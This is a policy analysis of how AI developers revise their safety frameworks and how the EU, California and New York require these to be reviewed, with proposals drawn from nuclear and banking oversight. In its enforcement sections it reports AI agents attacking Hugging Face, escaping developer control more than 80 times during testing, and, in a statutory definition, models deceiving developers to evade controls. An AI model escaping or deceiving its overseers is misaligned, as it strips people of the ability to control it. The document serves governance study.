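One of Anthropic's goals was to develop, by 1 January 2027, a method for finding ways around its own safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of outsiders paid to look for them. The company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026.

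#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds had proved harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but this did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

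Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. The company had expected the thresholds to help persuade other companies and governments to act, but national politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.

Finally, a single company acting alone might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cited, found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined the policy's intent.

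In the new policy, Anthropic adds the argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

#### Who approved it

When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic did not name the people who approved it. Under its procedure, the board makes the final decision, and nobody outside the company has to agree. When the French nuclear operator EDF found some of its safety deadlines too difficult, it had to ask the regulator to change them.

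#### Was the rewrite justified?

The best defence of version 3.0 is that a promise the company expects to break gives the public false assurance. Anthropic changed the policy before reaching the higher levels and said openly that it was loosening its commitments. The competitive argument is also plausible, especially if other developers are close behind and take fewer precautions.

But Anthropic's account gives some evidence for keeping firm commitments. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because it needed them to meet its own standard. The promise to pause would have mattered most when safeguards were late or expensive, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to drop it. The new goals may also motivate staff, and Anthropic met one of them almost three months early, but it doesn't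 have to stop anything if it misses one.

Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken their standards together. Version 3.0 makes this more likely, because each company can cite another's precautions as a reason to do less. The board and the trust must approve such arguments, which is a useful check, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

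Zhu criticises how Anthropic reported the changes. The study found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. Four strengthened a commitment and 26 added one. Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its commitments, but did not list the individual changes. For example, it didn't mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its commitments on security audits to the Frontier Compliance Framework without telling readers where to find them.

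Moving a commitment to another document can make later changes harder to follow, even if it doesn't weaken the commitment. By July 2026, Anthropic had published four versions of its compliance framework and removed the first three from the site that hosts it. Readers can see a list of changes but can't check it against the earlier versions.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor's equally dangerous model lacks comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and share information to support that claim.

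Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to use a model for serious cyberattacks, and a competitor releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. Many attackers will switch to the competitor's model, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. The safeguards may also get in the way of legitimate security researchers. OpenAI might therefore reduce its blocking rate to 80%.

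The argument works only if most attackers can and will switch. Some may not have access to the competitor's model, and others may benefit from using both. The competitor might also improve its safeguards a month later, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its own.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk. The clause in OpenAI's framework is narrower than the report suggests, because it lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards but not remove them. OpenAI itself judges the most important condition, whether the overall risk would rise, and this is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

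OpenAI's clause keeps its general requirement for safeguards but lets the company relax it after a competitor acts. Under its new policy, Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause, but will delay if it has a clear lead or if its competitors are careful too. OpenAI's approach is easier to monitor because the company must announce when it uses the exception.

### How openly developers report changes

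Zhu tested whether readers could learn what had changed in a framework from the developer's own account. The study traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. A change counted as material if it affected a commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible for it, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

For eight of the pairs, the developer had published a list of changes or an explanation in prose. These revisions contained 392 material changes. The developers' accounts omitted 118 of them (30%) and described another 134 only in general terms, such as by stating that some requirements had become less prescriptive. If such general descriptions don't count as identifying a change, developers failed to identify 252 changes (64%).

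The table shows recent revisions by the six largest developers in the study.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Developer's account | Changes not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Prose | 67% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | List | 57% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | Prose | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | List | 48% |
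| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | List | 67% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | List | 86% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | None | – |

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Meta and Google DeepMind show that later versions don't always get weaker, since Meta's revision and DeepMind's latest each strengthened more commitments than they weakened. Across all twelve pairs, however, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them.

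Developers were also less open about changes that weakened a commitment. They failed to fully identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The difference appeared in seven of the eight pairs, so no single company accounts for it.

Google DeepMind had set a threshold at a substantial acceleration in AI research from the 2020–2024 rate, and gave a doubling as an example. The new version of its framework refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is harder to test, yet the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI replaced a commitment to continue enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. It did not mention this in its list of twelve changes.

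Zhu does not conclude that the companies hid these changes deliberately. Staff who write an announcement may be more enthusiastic about what they have added. A weaker commitment is also not always worse. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule about how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities during tests, because it had found that such specific methods could quickly become outdated.

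#### How reliable are the figures?

A Claude model made the first pass through all 710 commitments, and Zhu then checked 244 individually and a sample of the rest. Repeat runs by the same model produced similar results, and Zhu re-examined the cases where the results differed from the earlier decisions. But Zhu was the only human judge, and Claude's developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

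Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty cases. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and whether a commitment had become weaker, but their agreement on whether the developer had fully announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about whether an account was specific enough. The 30% figure is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure.

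The result also depends on how finely the study divides each framework. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%. Zhu also counted changes that strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another as weakening, but excluding them lowers the 75% figure only to 70%.

The 64% also excludes five revisions for which Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. For one of these, from version 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found that the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries did not fully identify two of them. A redline doesn't show which edits are important, but readers can use it to check for themselves. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest recent revision.

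California's new duty to justify changes had no obvious effect. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before 2026 and 67% for the five afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

### Scores for the frameworks themselves

A framework can be weak even if its developer reports every change to it. Stelling and colleagues scored the content of twelve frameworks, giving Anthropic's the highest score and Cohere's the lowest.

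Developers could improve considerably by copying one another. A framework that matched the best score on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a framework would score 75% but the median was 20%. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a dedicated executive for risk. Companies can borrow such a role from other industries without waiting for advances in AI research.

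Most developers scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already identified. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because their frameworks used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A yearly review that checked only whether a company was following its framework would miss both problems.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies develop their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. The scores depend more on whether a commitment appears in the text than on how good it is, and they involve some subjective judgement. They are also going out of date, because Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have all revised their frameworks since the assessment. Zhu urges researchers to score each new version.

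## Laws that set a timetable for reviewing AI frameworks

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules requiring the largest AI developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In all three places, developers review their own frameworks and can change them without first getting an official's approval. The European Commission can act against a weak framework afterwards, while the two states can mostly enforce only what the developer has chosen to promise.

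### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the details and includes a chapter on safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter (encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

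A signatory must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the day it puts its model on the European market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable.
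- A serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks of its models are already unacceptable.
- The risks have changed materially, for instance because a safeguard has become less effective or a model has gained new abilities.

The second example includes incidents with other companies' models if they are similar. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could therefore have obliged other signatories to reassess their frameworks if it cast doubt on the safety of their own models. But each company decides for itself whether it has reasonable grounds.

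The assessment has two parts. The company first considers whether the framework is adequate for the risks of its models, taking into account how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. A periodic safety review of a nuclear plant also looks ahead, but for ten years. The company then examines whether it has followed the framework. It must record and explain each departure since the last assessment, and plan how to prevent further departures if they seem likely.

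A signatory that updates its framework must add a changelog describing what changed and why, with a version number and date. It must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update. It has to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

These duties to deliver and publish apply to the framework and its updates. If a company concludes that its framework needs no changes, it has no new version to send, so the AI Office may have to ask for evidence that the assessment took place.

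The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a company to restrict or recall the model. Under the AI Act, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Code can become outdated too. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, issued when the Commission published the final text, urged the Commission to review the safety chapter on a regular schedule, such as every two years. The IAEA has revised its guide to nuclear reviews much less often than that.

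### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

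The statute doesn't specify what the yearly review must cover. The developer need not involve an outsider or publish a record of the review. If the developer leaves the framework unchanged, the public may never learn how careful the review was. The framework must describe how the developer approaches updates, including any events that trigger one, but the developer chooses those events.

The statute also does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the developer makes the first judgement about which changes are material. xAI published its June 2026 revision without saying what had changed.

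SB 53 is stricter about compliance. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The same maximum applies if the developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or compliance, or fails to report a serious incident. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

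This duty makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for the framework, and nobody in the state government approves its content. The Attorney General could challenge a dishonest justification for a change, although the statute protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees who report a violation to the Attorney General are legally protected from retaliation, which could help the state discover that a company's published reasons weren't its real ones.

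An earlier draft of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final version only requires developers to describe how they approach using outside assessors. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment. It questions whether a law based on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risks.

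Under SB 53, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer can replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change SB 53's main definitions, such as "frontier model" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

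### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. Lawmakers then replaced the whole text, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

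*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. New York therefore also requires a yearly review and gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change. A developer that already complies in California should have little extra to do. New York's penalties can be higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

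The main difference is that New York is creating an office to run the law within its Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law firm Alston & Bird says the department will charge fees and publish an annual report on AI safety. Another firm, Davis Polk, says the office will enforce some provisions and the state's Attorney General will enforce others.

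An office with permanent staff and its own funding could follow developers' frameworks from year to year, while California relies on an Attorney General with many other responsibilities. But the Act doesn't give the office the powers that bank supervisors have over a recovery plan. Although the office can make rules to implement the Act, the Act lets developers choose their own thresholds.

### One raised threshold under three laws

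Suppose a developer's new model completes eight of 20 simulated attacks on well-defended computer networks without human help. Under the developer's framework, a model that completes at least five counts as dangerous, and only vetted customers may use it.

On 1 March 2027 the company raises the threshold from 5 to 12, arguing that the simulations are much easier than real attacks. On 15 March it releases the model to everyone.

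| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must provide | New framework, with a changelog giving its reasons | New framework and a justification | New framework and a justification |
| Deadline | 8 March | 31 March | 31 March |
| Who sees it | The AI Office in full; the public perhaps in summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
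| Can anyone block the change in advance? | No | No | No |
| What officials can do later | Investigate, demand safeguards, restrict or recall the model, impose a fine | Sue over a missing document, a false statement or a breach of the framework | Much the same as in California; the new office can also make rules |

The AI Office would receive the changelog a week before release. The Code also normally requires the company to give the Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale, so officials could compare the test result with both thresholds. They could ask for the evidence that the simulations are too easy. If other developers treated five successful attacks as dangerous, the Office could argue that the new threshold fell short of the state of the art that the Code requires. But the model might already have many users by the time the Office decided.

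Californians might not see the justification until 16 days after the release. The company would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, so readers could learn that the model had stayed below the threshold before learning why the company had changed it. The Attorney General could sue if the company knew its stated reason was false, but SB 53 would give the state no way to reject the new threshold if the company honestly believed a weak argument.

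In both states, the order of events affects whether the release is lawful. If the company had released the model to everyone in February 2027, it would have broken its own framework and risked a penalty. By changing the threshold first, it could lawfully release the same model with the same safeguards.

There is a reasonable case for letting the company make the change without permission. The simulations might really be too easy, and a developer that finds a threshold too high should be able to lower it the same day. A regulator that took six months to review each revision, as European bank supervisors can with a recovery plan, would delay improvements as well as dangerous changes. The case is weaker when a company relaxes a threshold that its next model has already crossed.

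### The first year of enforcement

The first yearly reviews have only recently come due. A model that went on the European market in August 2025, when the AI Act's rules for such models began to apply, would have needed its first assessment by August 2026. In California, a developer that published its framework on 1 January 2026 has until the end of the year to review it, and New York's timetable hasn't started.

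Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within weeks. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. The model was the first OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The group could not sue under SB 53, because only the Attorney General can.

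The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53's incident-reporting rules. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the attack fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

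In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it. The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The requirement would create an event trigger for a kind of accident that had already happened.

On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and obstructed the state's investigation. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over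 alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

Although these allegations resemble a breach of SB 53, Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, possibly because SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines and he also wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to reach $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

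The case suggests that general laws may matter more than the review timetable when something goes seriously wrong. It also shows how much a regulator can depend on the company for information. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and issued a subpoena on September 30, but in November it was still complaining that OpenAI had supplied little beyond blog posts and other public material.

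California has also begun to regulate auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires a state register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may assess whether a company's internal controls meet state law. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because national and international standards for AI audits were still developing.

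California's new laws would make it easier to require an outside review of safety frameworks, but SB 53 still leaves the yearly review to the developer. Connecticut and Virginia already had systems similar to California's, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Later in September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed in 2024 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

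### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government could end the American review duties before they have had much effect. The law firm Jones Walker notes that President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still needs either a court ruling against the state laws or an act of Congress that overrides them.

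In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft AI bill. It would require audits of the leading developers every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would also pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years.

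Those audits would be more frequent than the reviews in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and developers would not be the only ones judging themselves. But states could not enforce their own rules on AI development during the freeze. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

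The White House has since moved towards self-regulation. According to WilmerHale, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington in late September, while Newsom was deciding which bills to sign, and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Earlier that month, OpenAI urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do.

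The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025. It argues that neither the President nor a federal agency can erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections. However, Smith thinks the new Congress could pass a federal standard and oversee AI companies more strictly.

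## Which features could carry over to AI frameworks

The new AI laws copy the timetable of nuclear and banking reviews but little of their procedure. Legislators or developers could add much of that procedure to the yearly framework review without changing its frequency.

In December 2024, Microsoft, which has its own safety framework, gathered experts from eight fields to begin studying how other industries test for risk. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* contrasts strict testing before approval, as in nuclear power, with more adaptive methods such as bank stress tests. Strict testing gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to change. The adaptive methods are used more to inform people about risks than to trigger enforcement.

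The division is not that clear, because the Fed turns each stress test result into a binding capital requirement and a PSR examines a plant that is already running. Microsoft also found that the experts agreed early design choices are hard to undo, and this finding holds up better. The mortgage model that OFHEO never re-estimated is a costly example.

### Scope and cut-off date

In a PSR, the operator and regulator agree on the basis document before anyone knows the results. An AI developer's basis document would list the models, dangers and commitments under review, set out how reviewers will rank problems, and fix the definitions they use. If Anthropic had agreed on a basis document in June 2026, it would have had to use the old definition of the threshold for automated AI research in its August Risk Report, not the one adopted in July.

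Opinions differ on how much a review should cover. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want reviewers to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They propose examining the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it.

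OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law is narrower and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, and AI that speeds up its own development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this choice defensible but convenient for developers, since it leaves out fraud, privacy and most of the other harms that add to their everyday costs. A narrow review is easier to do well, but Japan's reviews left out tsunamis, which is a good reason not to let the reviewed company set the scope alone.

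A cut-off date looks harder to transfer, because AI changes so quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses when an important assumption fails. For example, a reviewer might find that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but make that finding valid only while the company keeps the same filter and nobody discovers a new way around it. If someone discovers one the next month, the company can't cite the finding until a reviewer has tested the filter again.

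The reviewers also need some freedom to follow up what they find. The regulator could let them widen the agreed scope but forbid the company to narrow it.

### Current best practice as the yardstick

PSR reviewers compare an old plant with today's standards. Reviewers of an AI framework could similarly check each clause and note where another developer's framework, or the EU's Code of Practice, is stricter. The developer would then have to adopt the stricter version or explain why that isn't reasonably practicable. Stelling and colleagues found that the typical framework falls far short of the best existing practice, so even this modest requirement would demand substantial changes.

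Nuclear regulators write two kinds of standards, according to *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* (Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues), the nuclear study in Microsoft's series. Prescriptive rules specify how to do something, while performance-based rules set a limit on risk and let the designer choose how to meet it. Under either kind, tests provide objective evidence that a plant complies.

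A prescriptive AI rule might require a particular filter for questions about biology, while a performance-based rule might accept any filter that stops 99% of a standard set of dangerous requests. Anthropic's current policy resembles the performance-based approach, since the company chooses its safeguards and argues that the remaining risk is low, although no outsider sets the limit on that risk.

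Setting that limit is the hard part. Amanda Craig Deckard, who works on public policy at Microsoft, says in the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that experts from single-purpose fields such as aviation and nuclear power could quickly say where they set risk thresholds. Experts on genome editing and nanoscience could not, because the risk depends on the use, as it does with AI. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI proposes that a government centre develop the measurements with the companies, which would give those companies a lot of influence over what counts as dangerous.

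Reviewers can already compare companies' governance without those measurements by checking whether each company has an executive responsible for risk, an internal auditor and a clear rule about who can stop a release.

Best practice can also be wrong across an entire industry, as it was when Japan's whole nuclear industry used the same method for estimating tsunamis. AI developers could also lower the standard together. To prevent this, reviewers could compare each commitment with the strongest version that any developer has published, including versions later dropped. A developer could still argue that a commitment had proved unworkable, but it would have to provide evidence.

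### Independent review

Nuclear operators do most of a periodic safety review themselves, and much of the review's independence comes from the regulator that checks their work. AI has few such regulators, so most proposals for AI rely on private reviewers.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of ambition for a voluntary review of whether a company follows its own framework.

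| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | Accounting firm with an organisation that tests AI models | Accounting firm with specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical evidence, such as system logs |
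| Method | Judge the framework's text directly | Turn the main commitments into a short list of checks | Use a detailed list of checks |
| Publication | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result; give selected outsiders a summary | Publish the summary; give selected outsiders the details |
| Response to failures | No delay to any work | Delay certain steps until a few key areas comply | Delay certain steps until more key areas comply |
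| Timing | Ad hoc | Yearly | Yearly |

Accounting firms know how to run a compliance review and protect confidential information, but they know little about advanced AI. Organisations such as METR have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining the two. They think leading companies could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version of the review on their first attempt.

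The choice of method matters because many frameworks are vague. A company might promise that its safety argument for a model will stay accurate after release. A reviewer can hardly test this promise directly, but can check whether two named employees monitor the argument and whether staff reconsider the threats every quarter and meet after each release.

Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could leak secrets and that employees may hide problems from them for fear of retaliation. Their paper cites research that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks by showing the most sensitive documents only on their own premises and recording which files each reviewer opens.

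A larger limitation is that these reviews cover only compliance. If a company deleted a promise shortly before breaking it, even a comprehensive review might find nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues go further and would have auditors compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

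- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and concentrate on particular systems.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more confidence because they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 would require auditors to take still less on trust, but it is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

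Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. Such a label would help readers avoid the mistake that Credit Suisse's green ratings encouraged. It also shows that private audits still need much improvement, since even a good AAL-2 report could not rule out that the company had misled the auditors.

#### Who pays the reviewer?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid rating agencies to assess them. A few large banks supplied much of this business, and the agencies badly underestimated the risks. The same conflict of interest could be worse in AI because the United States has only about five leading developers, so an auditor that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market.

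Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they may be inclined to favour a private market for audits.

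Khan asks why the government shouldn't do the reviews itself. Private assessors are useful when there is too much work for officials, which isn't yet the case with five developers. Officials also have access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The Fed shows that a regulator can run demanding tests of large companies, although it has secure funding and long experience. A new AI agency would have to compete with the developers for staff.

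### A regulator's decision

Nuclear and bank regulators can reject a review or plan and impose consequences. If AI developers needed similar sign-off, they could not raise a danger threshold or drop a safeguard until an official had accepted their reasons.

The American government has already stopped the use of a model without following any such procedure. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Companies and officials have since proposed three arrangements that would be more regular.

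#### Advice without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require a yearly independent audit of whether a developer follows its framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would also evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response.

If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Suppose CAISI has 60 days for each evaluation and enough staff for one at a time. If three companies submit models in the same week, two of them could be released without a finished evaluation. Khan therefore finds the scheme weakest when CAISI is busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission to release.

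The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, the state rules would disappear before their replacement could function.

#### Power to block

Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. This system is much closer to sign-off in nuclear regulation, but it applies to models, so a company might still weaken its framework without permission.

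#### An industry body under supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, supervised by a government agency, that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers. Thomas proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026. Google adopted the idea in June, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in July that he wanted one operating by the end of the year.

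In Thomas's design, every company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations would have to follow the body's rules. The body's staff would audit developers, and even models used only internally would have to pass its safety tests. A government supervisor would approve the rules, and could write its own if the body failed to act by a deadline. Companies could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

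Industry might capture such a body, so Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board. But each new independent member would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independents, so developers could veto the people meant to restrain them. The proposed funding is a better safeguard. A charge on companies that supply computing power would free the body from the kind of yearly budget fights in Congress that weakened OFHEO.

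#### Where the proposals stand

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it by late July. But in September the White House moved towards self-regulation. Any of these schemes would need legislation to bind developers fully, and Congress has not passed it.

A government with power over AI releases could abuse that power, for instance by punishing companies it disliked. Thomas argues that no American agency can now be fully independent, because the President can dismiss its leaders at will. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for protection. Court review and published reasons for decisions would also help.

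Regulators could also limit the delay by requiring approval only for changes that weaken a framework. A company could then strengthen a safeguard the same day, but would have to wait, perhaps for 30 days, before relaxing one. If the regulator needed longer, it would have to explain why, and the old rule would stay in force.

### A dated improvement plan

EDF had 105 deadlines to meet in 2025 because of one review of its oldest reactors. An AI developer's plan would be much shorter, but it would also give each accepted finding a date, a responsible person and a budget. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap already contains dated goals. Under a PSR-style plan, the company would need the regulator's agreement to postpone or drop a goal.

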